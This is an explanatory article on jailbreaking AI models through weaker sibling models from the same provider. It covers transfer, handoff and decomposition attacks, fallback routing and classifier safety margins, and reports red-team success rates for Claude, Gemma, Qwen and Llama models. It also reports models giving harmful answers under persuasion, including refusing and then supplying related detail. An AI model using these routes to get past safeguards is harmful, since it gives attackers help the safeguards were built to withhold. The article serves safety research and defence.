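# Jailbreaks That Use a Weaker Model from the Same Provider

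## What is a jailbreak that goes through a weaker sibling model?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce something its safeguards should block. Safeguards are anything that keeps a model from giving dangerous help, including its training, the filters around it, and the rules on who may use it. Providers, the companies that build these models, usually sell several at once. A user who cannot get past the strongest model's safeguards can therefore use a weaker model from the same provider, called a sibling, as part of the attempt. This pattern became widely known in June 2026 through a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, the model's provider, disputed the claim in comments to SecurityWeek.

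An attacker can combine a weaker model that responds to harmful requests but lacks the ability to fulfil them with a stronger model that has the ability but refuses. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) reports tests of this for one kind of harmful request, computer code with a deliberate security hole. The three versions of Claude 3 tested nearly always refused. Most of the weaker models nearly always responded, but they often could not write a working program. Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but dividing the work between them raised the rate to 43%. Another AI model, GPT-4, scored the programs. Human security experts might have scored some of them differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

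Two properties matter here: capability, meaning what a model is able to do, and willingness, meaning only how readily it answers instead of refusing.

| | Answers the request | Refuses the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to help** | A strong model with its safeguards lifted | A strong model on general sale |
| **Not able to help** | A weaker, lightly guarded sibling | A weaker sibling with firm safeguards |

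Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if it fails at the task for any reason. By that definition, three of the four combinations of ability and willingness are safe, and only a model that is both able and willing to do the task is dangerous by itself. In a jailbreak through a weaker sibling, an attacker combines an able model that refuses with a willing model that isn't able, and tries to complete a task that neither would complete alone.

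Providers can set how readily a model refuses requests separately from how capable it is. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted. OpenAI likewise offers approved organisations versions of its models that refuse less in cybersecurity work. Capability also differs a good deal between models from the same provider. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model on general sale at the time, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

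### Families and their safeguards

A model family is the set of models that one provider offers under a common name, usually in several sizes and generations. Models in the same family, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are siblings. Suppose a newspaper runs an assistant for its readers on two siblings, one small and cheap, the other large, and wants neither to give away the solution to this week's prize crossword. The large model could solve the whole grid, while the small one would get half the clues wrong.

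Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline such requests, so a reader who asks the large model for the solution gets a polite refusal and perhaps a hint.

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can stop the crossword request even when the large model would have complied. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes setting them to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin. In the newspaper's case, the classifier might block a reader's question about the history of crosswords.

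When a provider blocks a request, it can show a refusal or send the request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. In the crossword example, fallback would give the reader the small model's half-wrong grid. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 whenever its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. By August 2026, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the fallback model has less biological capability, so it cannot assist a malicious user as much. In the same announcement, Anthropic narrowed the classifier because it had been flagging everyday questions, such as what a set of lab results means. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* guidance similarly warns developers that some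 security-related requests may go to GPT-5.2.

Fallback differs from a jailbreak because the provider has chosen to have a weaker sibling answer a question that the stronger model would not, and the user gets no more than the weaker model can give. The two are easy to confuse because a weaker sibling also answers such a question in a jailbreak.

A jailbreak that wraps a request in a story is narrow if it gets only one answer out of the model, and universal if it unblocks a whole class of behaviour. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* similarly defines a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards, but doesn't specify how broad the bypass must be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more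 than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of serious misuse, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The 75% is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge rates as having produced a harmful answer. The judge is usually another AI model, and the rate depends heavily on its accuracy. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judge models from five companies and counted a success only when at least four of them agreed. Starting from 7,826 different harmful requests, the study still confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from its successor Fable 5.1. Low rates need particular care. In the first phase of the tests in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), most of the large models had attack success rates between 1.8% and 3.4%. A judge that wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless answers could have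 produced the lowest of those rates even if every jailbreak had failed.

### Three routes through a weaker model

In a **transfer** attack, the user finds an input that jailbreaks one model, the source, and then tries the same input on another, the target. In the newspaper's case, a reader works out which story gets past the small model's refusal, then tells the same story to the large one. The weaker model is only a cheaper or easier place to search for a jailbreak, and contributes nothing to the final answer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 models from three families and found that transfer was more likely when the jailbreak worked strongly on the source model and when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways internally. Sibling models are therefore a concern to the extent that they resemble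 each other internally, which sharing a provider does not guarantee.

In a **handoff**, the stronger model takes over a conversation in which the weaker one has already complied. After the small model produces its half-wrong crossword grid, the large model receives the whole exchange, including what looks like an assistant's earlier agreement to help. Systems routinely switch models mid-conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) lists upgrades, fallbacks and the routing of requests between providers as common causes. The study used harmless tasks, including answering a series of questions about a short passage. On that task, the model that took over sometimes stayed consistent with its predecessor's answers instead of checking them against the passage, which it still had.

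One model can pass another the text of the conversation or the intermediate results it computed and stored while processing that text. *CacheBridge* (2026) presents a way to convert those stored results from one member of a model family to another, which is meant to save computing time by sparing the second model from processing everything again.

There is some reason to expect that an inherited conversation also weakens refusals. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models facing a persistent adversarial user gave safe responses almost every time at first, but only about 45% of the time by the eleventh message. Meanwhile, the user's messages became less harmful on average, so the responses should have become safer again if the models had reacted only to the latest message. The experiment did not test a change of model, so it supports only the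 general point that refusal depends on the earlier conversation.

In a **decomposition** jailbreak, the user, or a weaker model acting for the user, splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. The stronger model answers the parts, and the weaker one plans the work and combines the answers. A crossword suits this method well because each clue is an ordinary vocabulary question and the weaker model only has to fill in the grid. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating intent from expertise, since only the weaker model receives the whole task.

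They also say that this is not a jailbreak, and strictly speaking they are right. The stronger model never produces anything that its safeguards should have blocked, and each of its answers might be acceptable on its own. Jones and colleagues likewise write that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse in this way. It belongs with transfer and handoff because the user combines two models to obtain something that the provider meant to withhold. But it calls for a different defence, because better refusals on the stronger model would help against transfer and handoff but would do little against a series of questions that there is no reason to refuse.

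All three routes differ from simply asking the weaker model, whose answers are limited by its own ability even if it never refuses. If those answers are good enough, the user doesn't need the stronger model. An experiment on any of the routes therefore needs to test the weaker model alone for comparison. For their cybersecurity tests, Russinovich and colleagues kept only tasks that the stronger model could do but refused under a strict safety instruction, and that the weaker model failed with the same tools but no outside help. Any later success had to come from combining the two models.

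Anthropic applies a similar idea in its draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The scale starts from capability gain, also called uplift, which is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models. A user gains nothing by working hard to get past the large model's refusal if the result is the same half-wrong grid that the small model produces without refusing.

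### Why closed siblings are hard to study

Most experiments on these routes do not use two commercial models from one provider. Angell and colleagues used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The three families they tested, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, contain siblings but lack the classifiers and fallback of a commercial service. Jones and colleagues paired Anthropic's models with weaker ones from Meta and Mistral. Russinovich and colleagues ran small models on their own machines and had them consult GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Khraishi and colleagues included closed siblings, among them three members of the GPT-5 line, but only on harmless tasks.

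Part of the difficulty is that providers of closed models do not normally allow access to a model's internal activity, which Angell and colleagues needed for their similarity measure. Even basic facts can be missing. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* compares small and large members of the Qwen2.5 and Llama families but leaves out Google's Gemini models because their sizes are not public.

An outsider also sees only the final response, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a Qwen model and tested them on other models. The attacks succeeded about 21% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less often than against several open models outside the Qwen family. The study lists possible reasons, including filters in the service, the size of the model and differences in training,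 but its design does not separate their effects. Someone comparing two closed siblings would have this problem with both, and the provider may have placed different filters in front of each.

Fallback also makes it harder to know which model is being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. According to the article, professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, although Anthropic had said it would inform users of every fallback. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because using the model meant letting Anthropic keep the data for 30 days.

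The provider can get around much of this. For its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests, so no fallback could affect the results. Outside researchers often lack such a baseline. When Russinovich and colleagues moved from testing cybersecurity to biological weapons, the providers' safeguards kept them from reliably measuring what the stronger models could do without restrictions. They could show that help improved the weaker model's answers, but not how much of the stronger model's ability the weaker model had gained.

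## How do safeguards differ between models from one provider?

A provider has good reasons to guard its models unevenly. In the crossword example, the newspaper would put most of its effort into guarding the large model, because the small one cannot solve the grid even if it never refuses. Classifiers also add computing costs and delay, and they annoy customers when they block harmless requests. These drawbacks matter most for small models, which people buy because they are cheap and fast. Staff time is limited too. In the month before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It could hardly do that for every model it sells.

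Some differences come only from a model's age. A model keeps the refusal training it had when it was released, and providers often keep selling it after they have learned to train newer models better. They can add a new classifier to an old model, but changing how the model itself responds means training it again.

### Matching safeguards to danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models on the same day under different protections. Claude Opus 4, the larger, had AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included classifiers against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lighter Level 2 protections. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need Level 3, but it had not established that it was. That autumn it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Level 3 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under Level 2. The Sonnet line had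 moved up a level in about four months, so a model's price tier did not determine its protections.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the thresholds in use by September 2026. A model reaches CB-1, the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Both thresholds come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for catastrophic risks. For cyberattacks, Anthropic uses two tiers from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union. A Tier 1 model gives useful help with known techniques but needs people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model could run the whole operation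 alone and develop new methods of attack.

Anthropic placed the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and in Tier 1, but these placements involve a good deal of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next version, released in November, had not reached CB-2 either, but asked what test result would have crossed the threshold. The tier also does not fully determine which safeguards a model gets. Mythos 5.1 stayed in the lower cyber tier, but its results were strong enough that Anthropic added further blocks to the public version.

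Safeguards depend on who is using the model as well as on what it can do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. The current pair works the same way, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In each pair, Mythos is no weaker than Fable, and only the access rule keeps it from ordinary users.

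Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model on general sale, mostly because it is better at writing exploits. When Anthropic tested both on known flaws in a version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. In a second test, on open-source software, each model found some flaw in about 79% of attempts, but Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only 4. Anthropic lets users of both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps defenders. But it set Fable 5.1's classifiers to a wider safety margin because that model is more capable.

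As a result, Fable 5.1 blocked more ordinary defensive coding than Opus 5 or the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, though less than Fable 5. Sonnet 5's safeguards also missed some requests to find flaws in compiled programs, which is more useful to an attacker who lacks the source code. At least in cybersecurity, Anthropic's less capable models have looser classifiers, as one would expect if the company matches safeguards to how dangerous each model is.

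A provider can also change a model's safeguards after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A ranking of one provider's models by strictness may therefore be out of date within weeks.

### The same attacks on three Claude models

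Providers' documents mostly describe what the safeguards should do. Testing how well they work requires attacking several models from the same provider in the same way and comparing the results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a red-team study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), did this for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its totals of confirmed harmful answers, given in the previous section, are a poor basis for comparison because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four attack methods and one of the campaigns against Fable 5 stopped partway.

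The study's 7,826 harmful requests fell into ten categories, from privacy violations to cyberattacks. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks using two methods. In tree search, it wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and developed the promising ones based on the target's replies. In persuasion, it rephrased the request once, without feedback, to make it seem acceptable. The study tried both methods on every request against all three Claude models, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model.

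Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were also tested against a method that repeatedly refined a single prompt, and against a set of fixed disguises such as encoding the text. The disguises succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

A fast automatic scorer picked out apparent successes for the panel of five judge models, four of which had to agree. The panel never saw anything the scorer had missed, so the true rates are probably higher than these:

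| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both methods together** | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| **Tree search** | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| **Persuasion** | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| **Attempts that drew any answer** | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| **Tree search, answered attempts only** | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| **Persuasion, answered attempts only** | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was the hardest model to jailbreak, however many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. Its immediate successor, Fable 5.1, was the newest model and the easiest to jailbreak when at least three judges had to agree. When the threshold was one or two votes, Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.1.

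An empty reply cannot count as harmful, so empty replies lower the attack success rate. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage under that method came from not answering. Persuasion, however, worked about 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, even among answered attempts.

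Leaving out the empty replies means comparing the models on different sets of prompts, and those that Fable 5 answered may have been unusually innocent-looking or well disguised. An empty reply also gives the user nothing, just as a refusal does. The adjusted figures therefore help to explain the gap, but they don't replace the original ones.

Franco attributes the empty replies to the models declining to engage. The study was not designed to model a real product's output filters and monitoring, but it accessed all three models through a hosted service, where a block by one of Anthropic's classifiers might also appear as an empty reply. If some of the empty replies were such blocks, part of Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks comes from the filters around it rather than the model itself.

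### Why they failed in different places

The three models had very different weak points. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests, giving harmful answers in 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those about exploits. Neither Fable model gave any harmful answers about exploits. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, followed by white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 had few weak points, but it was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

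In Franco's reading, attacks succeeded on Opus 4.8 when a request called for technical detail, and on Fable 5.1 when it came with a plausible professional purpose, such as a compliance team studying fraud. Anthropic's choices probably explain part of this difference. It launched Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin in cybersecurity than any earlier model had. Across all cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time on Fable 5, 1.17% on Fable 5.1, and 9.24% on Opus 4.8. As far as Anthropic's published descriptions show, no comparable classifier covered manipulation or office crime, so results there depended more on how the model itself responded.

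On most of its services, Anthropic reroutes flagged Fable 5.1 requests to Opus 4.8, which in this study was by far the easiest of the three models to jailbreak on cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts this because Opus 4.8 is much less able to do serious harm in that field.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairly well controlled, since both faced the same attacker in the same round. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model from the same line, and a better attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rate about equally for both methods, but among answered attempts the rise was enormous for persuasion and small for tree search. That argument isn't conclusive, because a more skilful attacker might gain much more from persuasion. Persuasion depends on writing one good prompt, while tree search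 gives even a clumsy attacker several tries and some feedback.

Franco's other argument is stronger. Under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from about 10% for Fable 5 to about 5% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was tested with a newer, better attacker, which should not have made it look safer, so the two models do differ. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody has retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

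Anthropic also found Fable 5.1 slightly weaker in its own tests, which did not involve Franco's attacker. With no extra safeguards, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Anthropic's reviewers found the newer model somewhat more susceptible to explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate. They also noticed that it sometimes refused a request and then gave closely related practical detail. Franco found the same pattern in roughly a fifth of the harmful answers, which opened with something like a refusal or a warning.

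However, Anthropic found that with the production safeguards on, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker seeking help with cyberattacks. Together, the two sets of tests make it likely that the model became easier to persuade while its cybersecurity protections stayed about as strong. The eighteenfold rise in Franco's headline persuasion rate, from 0.42% to 7.63%, is much less certain.

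### Safety across generations

Like Claude, Google's open-weight Gemma family has taken a step backwards in safety between versions. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, compared four generations of Gemma. Mitra ran an automated search three times against each model to develop a varied collection of jailbreak attempts. A judge model counted an attempt as a success if the answer was not a refusal and contained harmful content.

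| Generation | Size (billions of parameters) | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 1** | 7 | 21.3% |
| **Gemma 2** | 9 | 19.0% |
| **Gemma 3** | 12 | 33.7% |
| **Gemma 4** | 31 | 12.3% |

All three searches against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any of the three searches against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Chance alone would produce such a clean split one time in ten, since 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate them completely. Mitra therefore presents the pattern as directional and claims no statistical significance. A simpler test supports the pattern. Harmful requests sent without any search succeeded 11.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and about 5% of the time on each of the other two models.

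The success rates are also uncertain because they depend on the judge's labels. A larger model reviewed 46 of the answers that the first judge had labeled harmful and confirmed 34 of them. The definition of success affects the rates even more. In an earlier version of the paper, Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 34% to 69%, two to three times as high as under the later definition. The generations ranked in the same order under both definitions.

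As with Claude, the types of request Gemma was most vulnerable to changed between generations. The success rate for cybercrime requests fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, it rose from 16.7% on Gemma 2 to 79.6% on Gemma 3, and was still 52.8% on Gemma 4, the safest generation overall.

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 may have had weaker safeguards because it was the first generation to accept images, and the changes this required could have disrupted its earlier safety training. Gemma 4 accepts images too, so any such damage was avoidable. Google might equally have changed its training data or method, but only Google could say. Size may also matter, since each generation in the study was larger than the one before. *JailBound* likewise found a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model easier to jailbreak than both the smaller and the larger ones it tested.

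Knowing that one generation is weak does not by itself let a user jailbreak the next. When Mitra replayed each collection of jailbreaks on the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of attempts produced harmful content, and Gemma 4 was the most resistant.

Over longer periods, newer models seem to be better guarded. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a family. Individual releases can still be worse than their predecessors. Fable 5 was much better guarded than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was worse than both. The general trend is a reason to worry about old models that stay on sale, but a provider can't use it to tell whether its latest release is safer than the one before.

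### Is the smaller sibling less guarded?

The clearest evidence that it is comes from open-weight models. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* sent each model 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreaks. Success rates for the second set fell steeply as the models got larger:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5** | 70.8% (0.5 billion parameters) | 51.2% (7 billion) | 12.6% (72 billion) |
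| **Llama 3** | 65.6% (1 billion) | 53.8% (3 billion) | 17.4% (70 billion) |

The jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and by only 11 for the largest. The increase for the largest was still substantial, because its rate started at 1.8%. The jailbreaks multiplied its odds of giving a harmful answer (the chance of a harmful answer divided by the chance of a harmless one) by about 8, compared with 18 for the smallest. The twelve models in the study ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as with jailbreaks. A provider could therefore use plain requests to find which of two sibling models has weaker safeguards, but would badly underestimate the risk from both.

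The small and large models also differed in how they were run. The small ones ran in compressed form on a graphics chip in Google's free Colab service, while the large ones ran on commercial services, which may add their own protections or settings. The study did not run any model both ways, so its results don't show how much of the gap comes from size. The judge was also less reliable for the small models, whose replies were often muddled. In the smallest Qwen model, 31% of replies to the jailbreaks were neither a clear refusal nor clear help. But even if the judge wrongly counted every such reply as a success, most small models would still have been well behind the large ones in resisting jailbreaks.

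Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral-8x7B were exceptions to the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 25.4% of the jailbreaks, less than half the rate of the similarly sized Llama. Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, did so for 41.0%. Earlier research was also mixed. HarmBench, a widely used set of safety tests, showed no link between size and robustness within model families, and larger models were easier to attack in one group of DeepSeek models.

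An older experiment suggests why results vary so much. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 study from FAR.AI, tested Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data. The models worked as classifiers rather than chatbots, for instance separating spam from ordinary email, and the attacks tried to make them misclassify text. Without any training against attacks, larger models did only slightly better, and random differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size. When the researchers trained the models on attacks that had fooled them, the larger ones learned faster and ended up more robust. Only the larger models also became clearly better at resisting a new kind of attack after this training.

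On this evidence, size helps mainly because larger models gain more from safety training. A provider that trains a small model carefully and a large one carelessly could end up with a small model that is safer than the large one. However, the tasks were much simpler than refusing a harmful request, and the largest models compared had only about a billion parameters.

Very small models can also look safe because they are incompetent. *JailMeter* found that jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because the models couldn't follow complicated instructions and drifted off topic. That would help explain why *JailBound* found the highest success rates among mid-sized members of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families. For a user who turns to a weaker model for help, a confused answer is little more useful than a refusal.

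The gaps are much smaller between closed models from the same provider. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* found that Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 9.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 400 requests to each model, that 4-point gap could be due to chance. For plain requests, the rates were 2.0% and 1.8%.

Anthropic has published a broader comparison of how its models respond to plain requests in seven languages, without the classifiers that normally surround the models. It ran the test through the API, which developers use, and on the Claude.ai website, where it adds its own standing instructions.

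| | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, website | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 5** | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| **Opus 5** | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| **Fable 5** | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| **Fable 5.1** | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

Sonnet 5, the least capable of the four models, was at least as safe as Opus 5 and refused more harmless requests than any of the others. Switching Fable 5.1 from the API to the website made more difference than switching between any two models on the API. The tests used plain requests, so a determined attacker might still find larger differences.

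Very small open models therefore tend to have weaker safeguards than larger ones, and Anthropic's cheaper models tend to have less strict cybersecurity classifiers around them. But size doesn't reliably predict how firmly a current commercial model refuses by itself. Which model in a family refuses least depends on the subject and the release. In Franco's tests, attempts to get an exploit were most successful with Opus 4.8, the oldest and least capable of the three models, while attempts to get help with psychological manipulation were most successful with Fable 5.1, the newest and most capable.

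## When does a jailbreak found on one sibling work on another?

Searching for jailbreaks on a weakly guarded sibling is useful only if they also work on the stronger model, and often they don't. When Mitra replayed jailbreaks from one generation of Gemma on the others, fewer than 8% of the attempts produced harmful content. But a user may need only one jailbreak that transfers, so it matters which ones do and between which models.

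The broadest evidence is in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of Angell, Brinkmann and He's study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They sent every prompt ten times to each of 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and a judge model scored the roughly two million answers from 0 to 1. The models included seven from the Llama 3 series, seven Gemma models and six Qwen2.5 models, so 57 of the 190 possible pairs were siblings.

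Angell and colleagues repeated each prompt because a model's answers vary by chance. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1. They define a jailbreak's strength as its average score over ten answers from the source model, and its success as the highest of its ten scores on the target. Suppose a story gets the crossword solution out of the small model in six of ten attempts, and out of the large model in one of ten. If those answers score 1 and all the others 0, the story has a strength of 0.6 on the small model and a success of 1 on the large one.

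Taking the highest score across several attempts makes sense for security, since a user can try again after a failure. It also makes transfer look more common than it would with one attempt per prompt.

In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers are nowhere near enough. Angell's team later collected 10,000 answers to each of the same requests, without any jailbreak, and found that some requests drew a harmful answer only once in 1,000 or 5,000 tries. An answer that appears once in 1,000 tries has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten. Some jailbreaks that seemed not to transfer may therefore transfer, but only rarely.

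### Measuring how alike two models are

Models of different sizes have different numbers of parameters, so researchers can't compare their parameters one by one. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model treats as similar. They ran about 10,000 harmless prompts through a model and recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt, from a point in the middle or later part of the network. They then linked each prompt to its 100 nearest neighbours, the prompts with the most similar activity. One model might place a question about opera near questions about theatre, and another might place it near questions about Italy.

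The similarity of two models is the number of links they have in common, divided by the number of links that appear in either:

similarity = links in both models ÷ links in at least one of them

Suppose we pick four prompts from the collection and, in each model, link each prompt to its two nearest neighbours anywhere in the collection. Each model then has eight links. If the models share six links, there are 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 different links, and the similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. If they share only two, there are 14 different links, and the similarity is 2/14 ≈ 0.14.

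In the real measurement, two models with nothing in common would still share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, which gives a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5. At that level, two models share about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

Siblings were generally more alike than models from different companies, which is unsurprising because a provider often trains its models on the same data, or trains a small one on the answers of a larger one. Across all pairs, similarity and transfer were only loosely related, though more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But no highly similar pair showed weak transfer, so a provider whose models are highly similar by this measure should expect them to share jailbreaks. Low similarity is weaker evidence that models don't share jailbreaks, because the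 overall relationship was loose.

The transfer figure for each pair combined both directions, so it doesn't show whether jailbreaks transfer more easily from weaker models to stronger ones or the reverse. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explores using transfer from large models to small ones to detect jailbreaks.

A jailbreak's strength on the source model also helped predict whether it would transfer. Angell and colleagues explain both findings by how models represent requests internally. On their account, a jailbreak works by changing that representation so that the model no longer refuses. If a second model represents prompts similarly, the same wording should affect it similarly, and a strong effect is more likely to persist despite the differences between the two models.

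Persona-style jailbreaks, which put the request in ordinary language with a role, a story or a respectable purpose, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request's text. A cipher depends on how a particular model decodes it, and a model that can't decode it properly may answer a harmless misreading of the request. Someone searching for jailbreaks on a weak sibling would therefore miss a cipher that only the stronger model can read.

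An audience member at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet only the trained version would refuse harmful requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so a correlation found with them is more impressive, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. The reply works for the 20 models in the study, all of which had safety training. It is less reassuring for siblings that differ mainly in how firmly they refuse, because the similarity measure could miss that difference.

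### Does similarity cause the transfer?

Similar models might share jailbreaks for a reason other than their similarity, such as having had the same refusal training. To test this, Angell and colleagues made the models in each of three pairs more alike by training the smaller one on the larger one's answers to harmless requests, a process called distillation. They then checked whether jailbreaks transferred better from the smaller model to the larger, which is the direction that matters for an attack through a weaker sibling.

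Similarity rose most between a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Transfer rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new ones optimised on the smaller model. The gains were slight for the smallest models and greater for the larger ones. For some of the optimised jailbreaks, the transfer rate rose by about half.

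Shared refusal training can't easily explain this increase, because Qwen and Gemma come from different companies and the larger model did not change during the experiment. But distillation changes many things about the smaller model at once, and the researchers measured only similarity. They also tested just three pairs, with one training run each. Angell and colleagues earlier called the increase causal, but in the ICLR version they call it systematic, a more cautious word that suits the evidence better.

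Angell and colleagues also distilled one sibling into another, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers of an 8-billion-parameter one. This hardly changed how similar the two models were. They suggest that two models can only become so alike, and that siblings may already be close to that limit because of how providers train them. If so, a provider that builds its small model from its large one has already done much of what the researchers did when they distilled unrelated models.

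Distillation can pass on resistance too. One role-play jailbreak worked very well on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model until that model was distilled from a Llama model that resisted it. The Qwen model then began to resist it as well. Angell cautioned against reading much into a single example, and the training material included some refusals, which may account for part of the change. Still, the result fits the idea that similar models share strengths as well as weaknesses.

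### Why jailbreaks failed to pass between two Llama models

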